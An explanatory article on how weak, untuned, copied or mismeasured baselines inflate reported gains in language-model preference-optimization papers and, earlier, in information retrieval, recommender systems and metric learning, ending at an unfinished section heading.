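# Budget-limited baselines and inflated progress claims in alignment method papers

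## How an alignment paper measures a gain

Alignment methods are training techniques that bring a language model's answers closer to what people want from it. Researchers who propose a new method usually train a model with it, train the same model with older methods, and publish all the scores on a shared set of tests. The older methods are the baselines, and so is the starting model, before this training, if it appears in the table. The reported gain is the new method's published score minus a baseline's.

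Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared a new method of that name with eight older ones. These are three rows of their results, all for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate (%) | Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo judging (1–10) | MT-Bench, GPT-4 judging (1–10) |
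|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 | 6.6 | 7.7 |

Each row is one model. The SFT row is the starting model, trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate example answers. The other two rows show that model after further training, one with DPO (direct preference optimization, the standard method of its kind) and one with SimPO. For the percentages, another language model compared each answer with one from a fixed GPT-4 model and judged which was better. SimPO's raw win rate of 20.3 means the judge preferred its answer on about a fifth of the prompts. MT-Bench scores are grades out of ten.

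The reported gain over DPO is 3.8 points in the length-controlled column, 7.5 on Arena-Hard, and 0.1 or zero on MT-Bench. The gain over the SFT model is 15.8 points in the length-controlled column, and a paper without a DPO row could have truthfully reported that larger number.

Alignment papers still use tables like this. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) includes one for the same Llama model and the same two training datasets. In the length-controlled column, its own method scored 22.7, DPO 19.2, and SimPO, by now a baseline, 19.7. SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points in the paper that introduced it but by only 0.5 in this one, which proposed a different method. That drop of 3.3 points is most of the original gain. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, SimPO scored 0.4 points below DPO. Training details may well differ between the two papers, and one such pair is not enough to tell which figure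 is closer to the truth.

### From base model to preference optimization

A base model has learned only to continue text. SFT trains it to answer questions by raising the probability of example answers. For the Llama rows above, the examples came from UltraChat, a public set of about 200,000 dialogues. Preference optimization then trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Those pairs came from another public dataset, UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues also ran a version that skips the SFT step and starts from Meta's finished chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. That model scores 26.0 in the length-controlled column before any further training, against 6.2 for the SFT model above, so numbers from the two setups should not be compared with each other.

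*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an older way to use preferences, which relies on a reward model. After SFT, the researchers trained this separate model to read a prompt and an answer and rate the answer with a single number. The SFT model then wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty at every token, the word or word-piece that a model writes in one step, kept the model close to its SFT starting point. Without this penalty, training can drift toward answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not like. The procedure takes a lot of compute because it uses several models and generates new text throughout training.

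Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got rid of both the separate reward model and the fresh text. They started from the same goal, high reward with a penalty for drift, whose ideal solution has an exact formula. Solving that formula backwards gives the reward in terms of the model itself. It is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes an answer than the SFT model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For two answers to one prompt that extra term cancels. What remains is an ordinary loss on pairs:

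$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the better answer and y_l the worse one. The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The log ratio g(y) measures how much more probable the trained model makes an answer than the frozen copy does. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. The loss falls as the trained model favors the better answer over the worse one more strongly than the frozen copy does. SimPO uses the same form of loss but drops π_ref, uses the average log probability per token, and adds a target margin between the better answer and the worse one.

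Researchers choose settings called hyperparameters before training. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Another is β, which controls how tightly DPO keeps the model to its starting point. Suppose training has opened a gap of 10 between the two log ratios for a pair. With β at 0.1, the expression inside σ equals 1, and the pair's weight in the next update is σ(−1), or 0.27, up to a constant factor. Qu and colleagues call this weight the learning signal. With β at 0.01, the expression equals 0.1 and the weight is 0.48, barely below its starting value of 0.5. A low β therefore lets pairs keep pushing the model away from the SFT model long after a high β would have shrunk their weight.

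Both the learning rate and β can change the results substantially. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at different learning rates, the length-controlled win rate ran from 38.8% to 53.7%, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 77.9% to 57.4%. They also found that small values of β worked better in one setup, while a value of 10 worked better in another.

### How a judge's verdicts become a score

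Open-ended questions have no answer key, and human raters are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether a strong language model could replace them. An LLM judge receives the question with written instructions, and either compares two answers or grades one. GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. However, using a judge costs money, and judges have biases, including one that favors long answers. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, still relied on the same three judge benchmarks as the SimPO table.

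AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers and also acts as the judge. It receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the new one is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that answer length strongly affects this rate. GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when they asked it to be concise, and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the reference answer, and how difficult the instruction is. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, as if both answers were equally long. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores range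 only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raises the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

A win rate means little unless the reader knows which reference model was used. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports a length-controlled win rate of 95.5% against OpenAI's text-davinci-003. SimPO's 22.0% was measured against a far newer and stronger model, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

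*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts filtered from 200,000 real user queries. Each model's answers are compared with reference answers from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The judge works out its own solution before stating its preference on a five-point scale. It sees every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, giving 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley–Terry model converts these verdicts into a win rate by assigning each contestant a strength and deriving the chance of winning from the difference in strengths. Repeatedly resampling the verdicts gives a confidence interval. The usual version of Arena-Hard does not correct for answer length. Meng and colleagues suspected that this helped one of their baselines, whose answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's.

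MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and no reference model. A judge grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average. The score depends a good deal on the judge. In the table above, the same DPO model gets 7.7 from GPT-4 and 6.5 from GPT-4 Turbo. MT-Bench also separates models poorly, so a gain of 0.1 is almost no evidence of improvement. Li and colleagues compared 20 well-known models and found that 22.6% of pairs had non-overlapping confidence intervals on MT-Bench, against 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 87.4% on Arena-Hard.

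### Five forms of weak baseline

A weak baseline scores lower than it would if researchers had chosen, tuned, implemented and measured it properly. It can be missing, untuned, copied from another paper, or implemented or measured incorrectly.

A baseline is absent when a paper's results table leaves out a serious competitor, so a weaker method becomes the one to beat. SimPO's table, for example, leaves out PPO. Meng and colleagues cite in a footnote other papers that compare PPO with DPO, and leave a comparison of PPO with SimPO to future work.

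An untuned baseline runs at default or borrowed settings, while the new method's settings are chosen by a search. Meng and colleagues suspect that earlier work underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported baseline scores that were too low. In their own comparison, they tuned the settings of every method.

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) almost certainly copied its DPO results from the SimPO paper published two years earlier. All twelve scores in the row, across four model setups, are identical, and separate training runs would hardly agree to the last decimal. A copied score can be sound, but it reflects another lab's judge version, software and luck. When Li and Xu retrained SimPO with exactly its published settings, they got a length-controlled win rate of 51.9, compared with 53.7 in the original paper.

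A wrongly implemented baseline runs on code that departs from what the method's inventors specified, but a departure is not always clearly an error. Meng and colleagues trained one baseline, KTO, with a different optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) from the one its inventors had used. They disclosed the change, but readers could not tell from a results table alone whether such a change was deliberate or accidental.

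Wrong measurement means scoring a baseline under worse or different conditions than the new method. Li and Xu's results show how using different judges could distort a comparison. Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no further training scores 26.0 on AlpacaEval 2 when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, and 45.8 when a Llama model is. Their new method, UIDPO, scores 63.2 with the Llama judge. Compared with SimPO's published score of 53.7, which came from GPT-4 Turbo, that would look like a gain of 9.5 points. Li and Xu instead scored their own retrained SimPO with both judges. UIDPO was 2.4 points ahead with the Llama judge and 2.9 behind with GPT-4 Turbo. They put the random error at around 2.5 points, so neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better.

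Outsiders often cannot tell which form they are looking at. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports a length-controlled win rate of 25.91 for SimPO, while the SimPO paper reported 53.7 with the same starting model and preference data. A different judge, a poor learning rate or a bug might explain the difference. The best method in the newer paper beats SimPO by 0.66 points, far less than the unexplained difference of nearly 28 points between the two SimPO results.

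Researchers can use a weak baseline in good faith. Li and Xu used the Llama judge because they were short of time and paid GPT-4 tokens, and they marked the affected scores. People who have spent months on a method also know its good settings far better than those of competing methods, and they may have little computing time left for the others.

### An accounting identity for reported gains

It helps to split a reported gain into parts:

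**Reported gain = true advantage + baseline shortfall + advantage from extra tuning tries + judge bias + chance**

The true advantage is the average difference in score, over many seeds, that the two methods would show if both ran correctly, had the same tuning budget, and were scored by an unbiased judge. The tuning budget is the number of hyperparameter settings that researchers try before reporting the best score, and a seed is the number that fixes the randomness of a training run. Baseline shortfall is how much lower the baseline scored because of any of the five forms of weakness. If the baseline is absent, the shortfall is the difference in score between the missing competitor and the method used in its place. Judge bias is how much more the judge overrates the new method's answers than the baseline's. Chance is the part of the measured gain that would change on a rerun with other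 seeds or prompts.

Tuning could count under two terms, so the shared budget separates them. Shortfall covers what the baseline lost by getting fewer tries than that budget, and extra tuning covers what the new method gained by getting more. Judges need a similar rule. If the baseline's score came from a different judge, the effect counts as shortfall. The judge bias term covers a single judge that scores both methods and happens to favor the new one.

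All the numbers in the following example are invented. The shared budget is twelve tries; the baseline got one and the new method forty.

| Invented example, win rate in points | New method | Baseline | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair score at twelve tries each (true advantage) | 25.5 | 24.5 | +1.0 |
| Baseline left at default settings (shortfall) | 0 | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| Extra tuning tries | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
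| Judge bias | +2.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Chance | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Published score | 29.5 | 21.5 | +8.0 |

The paper in this example would report a gain of 8 points, but a user who switched methods could expect a gain of 1. No single entry is implausible. The shortfall of 3 points is a fifth of the difference that the learning rate alone made to SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the 1 point from luck is well within the error that Li and Xu observed.

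A published table shows only the left side of the identity. Estimating each term on the right requires a separate experiment, such as a proper search for the baseline's settings, equal tries for both methods, a second judge or human raters, or repeated runs with new seeds. Some papers report part of the chance term. SimPO's raw win rate is 4.8 points above DPO's in the opening table, and Meng and colleagues list standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.1 points for the two scores, so luck in the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain that lead. But sampling 805 prompts would by itself produce deviations of about that size, so the listed figures probably leave out the variation between training runs. The terms can also be negative. If the judge is biased against the new method's style, or the baseline had the lucky seed, the published gain is too small.

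## Weak baselines in information retrieval, recommender systems and metric learning

Researchers in older fields published gains over weak baselines before alignment researchers did. Between 2009 and 2021, researchers in information retrieval, recommender systems and metric learning reexamined their own literature to see how much of the reported progress was real. Some collected years of published scores on the same test collection and looked for a rising trend. Others reran old methods with proper tuning. They were mostly measuring baseline shortfall, and in many papers it was as large as the whole reported gain.

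### A decade of search papers without a trend

Information retrieval is the study of search. In its classic task, ad hoc retrieval, a system ranks a fixed collection of documents by relevance to a new query. Researchers test these systems on collections from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, whose organizers supply documents, queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant. Teams submit their rankings, called runs, so each collection has a best and a median score from that year's runs.

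The usual score is average precision. Each relevant document gets a value, which is the share of relevant documents among all those ranked at or above it, and average precision is the mean of these values. If a query has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, the values are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. Papers report the mean over all queries.

In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues (2009) reviewed eleven years of papers from SIGIR, the field's main conference, and five years from CIKM. They found 108 papers with scores on TREC collections. Many claimed significant improvements, yet scores on the ad hoc collections did not rise between 1998 and 2008. A paper's final score depended more on its baseline's score than on its publication year. Only three papers beat the best automatic run from the original TREC competition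 on any ad hoc collection. Terrier, a publicly available search system released in 2005, scored 0.248 on the TREC 7 collection, better than all but four of the results published since its release.

The best run in a competition is a harsh standard, since the top entry among many owes something to luck. Armstrong and colleagues concede this, but point out that only the original teams had to work without hindsight. They also found that scores kept improving on a web search task from 2003, so their way of tabulating results could detect progress. Comparing results across papers was hard in any case, because the 108 papers used 83 different test collections, most of them drawn from the same eleven originals.

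The result does not prove that search had not improved at all, though other researchers later cited it as proof. In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (2016), Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues re-examined the plots in the longer version of the survey, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues' *Improvements that don't add up* (2009), and noticed that they mixed queries of different lengths. TREC supplies each query as a short title with a longer description and narrative. The top TREC scores usually came from systems that used all of this text, while many papers used only the title. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared only title-only results, they found that published papers had beaten the best TREC score more than once on every collection they replotted, and that on two collections most of the papers had. The correction does not change the finding that many papers used very weak baselines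 and that reviewers accepted them.

### Why the gains did not add up

A field can publish dozens of honest improvements and still make almost no progress. Suppose someone searches for "car". One technique adds frequent words from the top results to the query, so that documents about automobiles match too. Another adds synonyms from a dictionary. Each improves a bare system, so each inventor can report a real gain. But a system with both may do little better than a system with one, because the second technique mostly finds documents that the first has already found.

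Researchers call this a failure of additivity. If a baseline system B scores S(B), and scores S(B + A) with technique A added, then the gain from A is S(B + A) − S(B). Gains are additive if this difference is about the same for every baseline. Armstrong and colleagues tested this by switching common techniques on and off in a single search engine. According to Kharazmi and colleagues, the gains in that test were additive on average, but the benefit of one technique depended on which others were already running.

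Kharazmi and colleagues then ran a much broader test with newer techniques. They took 71 runs that teams had submitted to TREC's web track and applied nine variants of diversification to each. Diversification reorders search results so that the top of the list covers several meanings of an ambiguous query. They sorted the runs into weak, medium and strong by their original score and counted how many changed by a statistically significant amount. Five of the nine variants show the range:

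| Diversification technique | Weak runs improved (of 19) | Medium runs improved (of 42) | Strong runs improved (of 10) | Strong runs made worse (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xQuAD, official TREC subtopics | 18 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| IASelect, official TREC subtopics | 18 | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| IASelect, subtopics from a web directory | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| MPT, no subtopics | 6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| FLA, no subtopics | 8 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

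The first two rows show the techniques under the most favorable conditions, because the official subtopics draw on the relevance judgments, which a working search engine would not have. Even then, xQuAD improved only one strong run in ten, compared with 18 of 19 weak runs. With realistic information or none, the techniques still helped some weak runs, but they harmed strong runs more often than they helped them.

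The strong runs still had room to improve. Kharazmi and colleagues reordered each run's top 100 documents with full knowledge of the right answers, and these ideal orderings scored 24% higher on average than the diversified ones, for strong runs as well as weak ones. They also reexamined another team's experiment on searching short messages, adding 30 baseline runs, and saw the same pattern. Testing against many weak baselines helped only slightly. If a technique improved at least three quarters of them, one could be fairly confident that it would not damage a strong system, but not that it would improve one. In seven diversification papers from 2010 to 2012, 44% of the baselines were weak by this classification, 56% were medium and none were strong.

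This complicates the accounting identity for reported gains, because a method's true advantage is always relative to a particular baseline. Even if a paper tunes and runs a weak baseline correctly and measures the gain accurately, an engineer whose system already does most of what the new method does will see little of that gain.

### Neural rankers against a tuned classic

Nearly ten years after the first survey, Jimmy Lin of the University of Waterloo complained that little had changed. His opinion essay, *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018), criticized a wave of papers that used neural networks to rank documents. Lin took two recent papers from top conferences, which he left anonymous, and compared their results with those of a carefully tuned older method. He used the Robust04 collection from TREC 2004, which has about 250 queries over news articles, and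 split the queries into the same training and test sets as each paper.

The older method combines BM25 and RM3. BM25 is a ranking formula from the 1990s that scores a document by how often the query words occur in it, with more weight for rare words and a correction for document length. RM3 takes characteristic words from the documents that rank highest in a first search, adds them to the query, and searches again. Lin tuned both by brute force, trying 760 combinations of settings for BM25 and 27,500 for RM3.

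The first paper reported an average precision of 0.2971 for its best neural model and 0.2865 for its best non-neural baseline. Lin's BM25 with RM3 scored 0.2954 or 0.2973, depending on the tuning procedure, so the reported gain of about 0.011 mostly disappeared. The second paper described its baselines as very strong, and its best model scored 0.272 against 0.250 for the stronger one. Lin's version of the old method scored 0.2991. However, the second paper's main experiments were on a different collection, and its improvement over earlier neural models was real.

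Lin mainly blames insufficient tuning, but in the second paper, leaving out a baseline seems to have mattered more, judging by his own numbers. That paper reported 0.238 for plain BM25. Lin's tuned BM25 reached 0.2528, and adding RM3 raised it to 0.2991. About three quarters of the total difference therefore came from RM3, which the paper had left out, and the rest from a better-tuned or better-implemented BM25. The first paper tuned its basic ranking formula as well as Lin did, but it added RM3 to that formula, and Lin got a better result by adding RM3 to BM25.

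Lin admitted that two papers were only anecdotal evidence. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which Lin co-authored, followed up with a survey of publications from 2005 on that had used Robust04. It extracted average precision from 109 papers, 18 of them neural. In 36 papers (33%), the baseline scored below 0.258, the median of the comparable TREC runs from 2004. In 25 papers, even the best new result was below that median. Only six papers beat the best TREC run, which scored 0.333, and the highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009. Some of the surveyed papers aimed to improve something other than accuracy, such as speed, but that can hardly explain so many low baselines.

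In their survey, Yang and colleagues also ran BM25 with RM3 at the default settings of Anserini, a free toolkit. The best results in 65 of the 109 papers, and in 12 of the 18 neural ones, fell below this untuned run, so most authors could have discovered the problem without a search as exhaustive as Lin's.

They then tested additivity for neural rankers by using five published neural models to rerank the results of the tuned BM25 and RM3 run, and blending the old and new scores. The run scored 0.3033 before reranking. DRMM raised this to 0.3152, a significant difference (p = 0.0032), while the other four models changed it by between −0.0038 and +0.0018. DRMM's inventors had originally reported a gain of 0.024 over plain BM25, from 0.255 to 0.279. The gain over the strong baseline was 0.012, about half as large.

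The paper acknowledges two limits. The test used one toolkit's versions of the five models, and it trained them only on the TREC judgments, which may be too little data for models that try to learn meaning instead of matching words. The four failures show only that these models did not help under those conditions, and neural ranking succeeded soon afterward.

### Lin's recantation

Google released BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of ordinary text, in October 2018, shortly before Lin's essay appeared. In *The neural hype, justified!* (December 2019), Lin publicly withdrew his skepticism. *情報検索コミュニティにおけるニューラルネットワーク* ("Neural networks in the information retrieval community"), a Japanese review of the piece by Keyaki (欅, 2022), explains that Lin changed his mind because BERT and related models had improved search accuracy by a large and real margin with only light further training.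 The light training requirement also answered Lin's earlier complaint that the impressive neural results depended on records of user behavior that only large search companies had.

Yang and colleagues' paper contains an early sign of how big the change was. Besides average precision, it reports nDCG@20, which scores the first twenty results and gives more credit to relevant documents near the top. The tuned BM25 and RM3 run scored 0.4514, and DRMM raised this to 0.4718. The best published score they knew of was 0.5381, from CEDR, a model built on BERT. CEDR's lead over the tuned baseline is about four times DRMM's, though the comparison is rough because the experiments may have divided the queries differently.

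Rau and Kamps (2022), in *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?*, likewise describe the gains over traditional retrieval as substantial. They add that the evidence comes mainly from one family of test collections, built around Microsoft's MS MARCO dataset, and that researchers only partly understand why the models do better. The better models are also slower; Keyaki reproduces a comparison in which BERT takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as BM25 to answer a query.

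Lin changed his mind about the technology, but BERT's success doesn't change the finding that the methods in the two 2018 papers fail to beat BM25 with RM3 by any clear margin. If anything, the episode supports his insistence on strong baselines. Comparison with a tuned BM25 and RM3 baseline could show that earlier rankers added almost nothing and BERT added a lot, while both would have looked like progress against the weak baselines in the literature.

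### Recommender systems

The same question came up for systems that recommend films, songs or articles. In top-n recommendation, a system uses a record of which users chose which items to produce a short ranked list of other items for each user. By the late 2010s most new methods used neural networks.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers on neural methods from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. Where code or data was missing, they contacted the original researchers and waited 30 days for a reply. They could rerun only 7 of the 18. For these 7, they kept the original code and data and, with one exception, the published settings. They then added simple baselines, each tuned with a budget of 35 settings.

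The crudest baseline recommends the most popular items to everyone. ItemKNN recommends items whose past users overlap with the users of items that a person has already chosen, and some versions also compare the content of the items. RP³β follows random paths from a user to an item, on to another user of that item, and then to that user's other items, with a correction so that popular items do not dominate. This table gives one result for each of the seven neural methods:

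| Neural method | Dataset and measure | Neural score | Best simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | Pinterest, hit rate in top 5 | 0.6872 | 0.7018 (RP³β) |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100k, precision in top 10 | 0.3077 | 0.3327 (ItemKNN) |
| CVAE | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 0.0772 | 0.1837 (ItemKNN with content) |
| CDL | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 0.0543 | 0.2135 (ItemKNN, content only) |
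| NeuMF | Pinterest, hit rate in top 5 | 0.7024 | 0.7105 (RP³β) |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens 1M, recall in top 20 | 0.1843 | 0.2910 (RP³β) |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall in top 20 | 0.2626 | 0.2196 (RP³β) |

A single column per method leaves out some results. CVAE and CDL did better than the simple baselines on some datasets for recommendation lists of 100 items or more. NeuMF clearly beat the simple baselines on a second dataset, MovieLens 1M, with a hit rate of 0.5486 against 0.4922, although SLIM, a linear method from 2011, reached 0.5589. CMN did worse than the list of most popular items on the Epinions dataset, scoring 0.4195 against 0.5429. Only Mult-VAE beat all the simple baselines everywhere. On the Netflix data, its recall was slightly higher than that of a tuned SLIM, and the two were practically level on nDCG, the measure for which both had been optimized.

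Several of the original gains also rested on faulty measurement. The code for MCRec and NeuMF used scores on the test data to decide when to stop training, which let the test data influence the new method. SpectralCF's recall was 50% above the best baseline's on the MovieLens data split that its inventors had shared, but popular items were much more common in that test set than a random split would produce. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random splits, following the description in the paper, SpectralCF fell slightly below the popularity list. They asked its inventors about the discrepancy and got no explanation.

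Comparing one neural method with the best of five or more baselines gives the old methods several chances to win. That could matter for small differences such as NeuMF's on Pinterest, but it is a poor explanation for CDL, which had a quarter of the recall of the best baseline. The original authors had also chosen their own settings on the same datasets, so the neural methods had some tuning. Nobody can know how the methods from the 11 papers that would not run would have performed.

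If each neural method has to beat only the previous one, a line of work can improve steadily without ever catching up with methods outside it. CVAE, for example, outperformed CDL, a baseline in the original CVAE paper, both there and in the rerun, but both methods scored below a simple comparison of article content in most configurations. Later papers likewise treated NeuMF as a state-of-the-art baseline, although RP³β matched or beat it on one of the two datasets in the original NeuMF paper.

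*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, found much the same. The researchers widened the search to 26 papers, of which they could rerun 12, and raised the budget to 50 settings per baseline. Nearest-neighbor methods and other simple approaches beat 8 of the 12 neural methods. When the researchers added established linear models and matrix factorization, which describes each user and item by a short list of learned numbers, only one neural method remained clearly ahead, and only on one dataset.

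The same paper reports that Rendle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about rating prediction, the task of predicting how many stars a user will give an item. Many algorithms from 2015 to 2019 failed to outperform properly tuned older ones. Rendle and colleagues partly blame the lack of standard benchmarks. Without a shared test on which many teams have already tuned a baseline thoroughly, a researcher cannot easily notice that a baseline's score is too low.

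### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images of the same kind end up close together. A typical test uses photographs of bird species absent from the training data. Precision at 1 is the share of these photographs whose nearest neighbor in the test set shows the same species.

Most papers in this field propose a new loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Two losses from 2006 serve as the classic baselines:

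$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = [\,d_p - m_{\text{pos}}\,]_+ + [\,m_{\text{neg}} - d_n\,]_+, \qquad L_{\text{triplet}} = [\,d_{ap} - d_{an} + m\,]_+$$

The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. In the contrastive loss, d_p is the distance between two images of the same kind and d_n the distance between two of different kinds. Training reduces d_p until it is below m_pos and increases d_n until it is above m_neg. The triplet loss compares an image a with one image of the same kind and one of a different kind, and requires a to be farther from the different one by a margin of at least m.

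Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many papers from the late 2010s claimed relative gains of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss. They then examined how the papers arrived at these numbers.

Competing methods often used different networks. The standard pretrained network GoogleNet gets 41.1% on the bird dataset CUB200 before any metric learning, while a newer one, ResNet50, gets 48.7%. A widely cited 2017 paper trained its own method on ResNet50 and compared it with results from GoogleNet, which gave it a starting advantage of more than seven points. Some papers also used larger embeddings, or cropped the training images in a more elaborate way than they described. The code for one 2019 paper froze part of the network during training, which its authors commented was worth two points on CUB200, but the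 paper did not mention it.

Worse, most papers did not set aside a validation set, which is data used to choose settings. Researchers instead checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the highest. This can benefit both a new method and its baselines, but it benefits the method that gets more attempts more, because the highest score tends to rise with the number of attempts. Few papers gave confidence intervals, although many gains were only a few points.

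Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the classic losses' low scores to a 2016 paper whose implementation used only a small part of the available comparisons. From a batch of N images, it drew N/2 pairs for the contrastive loss, so a batch of 32 would give 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set the triplet margin to 1, although values around 0.1 tend to work best. Most later papers copied these scores as their baselines instead of running the losses again.

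Musgrave and colleagues retested 14 methods using the same pretrained network, embedding size, batch size and image cropping. For each method and dataset, they ran an automatic search over 50 combinations of the loss's own settings. They evaluated each combination with four training runs, each holding out a different quarter of the training classes for validation. The search did not use the test classes. They then trained each method ten more times with the best settings and reported averages with 95% confidence intervals. If every search ran in full, the searches alone took 8,400 training runs (14 methods × 3 datasets × 50 combinations × 4 runs).

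Some of the results, as precision at 1 in percent for single models:

| Loss (year) | CUB200 (birds) | Cars196 (car models) | SOP (online products) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network only | 50.5 | 43.3 | 47.3 |
| Contrastive (2006) | 59.7 | 69.8 | 69.3 |
| Triplet (2006) | 55.8 | 65.7 | 67.3 |
| ProxyNCA (2017) | 57.9 | 73.5 | 71.3 |
| CosFace (2018) | 59.6 | 74.7 | 70.7 |
| ArcFace (2019) | 60.2 | 72.1 | 70.9 |
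| SoftTriple (2019) | 59.9 | 73.7 | 70.9 |
| FastAP (2019) | 55.6 | 65.1 | 68.1 |

Thirteen years of new losses improved on the contrastive loss by less than half a point on the bird dataset, about the width of the error bars. On the car dataset, the best newer loss is 4.9 points ahead, a relative gain of 7% and well outside the error. So there was progress, but it was a small fraction of the 100% gain reported in the papers. Two of the strongest losses in the table, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition. Metric learning papers had consistently left them out of their comparisons, although neither loss is specific to faces.

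Testing every method under the same conditions can still be unfair to some of them. FastAP performed poorly with batches of 32 images, but it caught up with the other methods on the bird dataset when Musgrave and colleagues increased the batch size to 256. A method that depends on a particular setting will look worse than it is if that setting is fixed at an unsuitable value. The retest is therefore strong evidence that the old losses had been underrated, but weaker evidence about the exact order of the new ones.

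### How far cost explains the neglect

Limited computing budgets plausibly explain some of these weak baselines. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues note that tuning a neural recommender can take days or weeks even on a small dataset. Few groups would have the compute for the thousands of training runs in a comparison like Musgrave's.

But many of the neglected baselines require almost no resources. A popularity list requires only counting. RP³β and its simpler relative P³α take little compute, yet Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues describe them in the 2021 study as almost unknown in the field, judging by how seldom they were cited. Anserini users could produce a decent BM25 and RM3 run by copying a few commands from its instructions, and that run beat most of the neural papers in the Robust04 survey without any tuning. A proper contrastive loss takes much the same kind of training run as the new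 loss it is compared with. Researchers with the resources to develop a new method also had enough for at least one good baseline run.

Besides computing time, a baseline requires someone to know that the method exists, find working code and fit it to the data. A student who learned the field after neural networks arrived may never have heard of RM3. In 2009, Armstrong and colleagues tried to remove this obstacle with EvaluatIR, a free online database where researchers could compare their own results with existing runs. According to Lin, it never became widely used. One reason, which its creators had foreseen, was that researchers who used it risked having their papers rejected, because few new methods could compete with the established systems in the database.

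Lin describes this as a collective action problem. Journals and conferences expect a new method to beat its baselines, which is harder when the baselines are well tuned. A group that tunes its baselines well therefore publishes less for the same effort than competitors that don't. He does not accuse anyone of cheating, and thinks that ordinary confirmation bias plays a part, since researchers have little reason to question a baseline that their method has just beaten. None of these studies interviewed researchers about their choices, so the relative weight of habit, ignorance and incentives remains a matter of judgment. Limited compute can't be the whole explanation, because researchers also neglected baselines that need almost none.

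Lin praised researchers in language processing for copying the results table of the previous best paper and adding a row for their own method, because this stops them from quietly omitting a strong competitor. But copying can also preserve a badly implemented baseline, as it did for years in metric learning.

Lin wanted conference chairs to ban weak baselines. He also proposed that the research community build a shared leaderboard that would run submitted code on hidden test data. Warnings alone had achieved little. The 2009 survey inspired workshops and conference sessions on reproducibility and had more than 130 citations by October 2018, yet a third of the papers in the Robust04 survey had baselines below the TREC median. In recommender research, code sharing became more common over the years that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues studied. They suggest that reviewers' expectations helped,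 and mention the KDD conference, where reproducibility counts in a paper's favor. They could rerun three of four papers from KDD but only one of seven from RecSys, the field's specialist conference. This difference is consistent with authors responding to what reviewers reward, but with so few papers it could be chance.

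## What baselines cost to train, and which ones papers run

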